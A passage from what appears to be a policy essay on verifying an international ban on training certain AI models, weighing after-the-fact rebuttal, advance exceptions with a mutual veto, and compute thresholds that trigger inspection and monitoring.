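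However, a state could abuse rebuttal by describing a general model as a medical one, filing a long technical defence and continuing to train the model while the other side studied the defence. By the time anybody rejected the defence, the model would exist and its developer could have copied it. Allowing rebuttal after training has started is therefore a poor fit for a ban meant to prevent the model from being trained at all.

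Asking for an exception beforehand keeps much of the benefit with less of the danger, because the run can't start until the other side agrees and inspectors can check the code and data before there is a model to steal. But a state could refuse a harmless project just to slow a competitor. The agreement could require written reasons for each refusal, which would make such obstruction more embarrassing, but neither country could be forced to approve a run while both keep a veto.

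A rebuttable threshold is easier to accept if crossing it leads only to an inspection. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a compute threshold marks the amount above which a violation becomes possible, so states must verify how anyone uses compute above it. A harmless project above the threshold must pass a check, but it hasn't broken the agreement. States could presume that any project over that amount needs full monitoring, then relax the monitoring once inspectors from both sides were satisfied. If the inspectors disagreed, full monitoring would continue, which is safer than leaving each side to decide whether the other has broken a ban.
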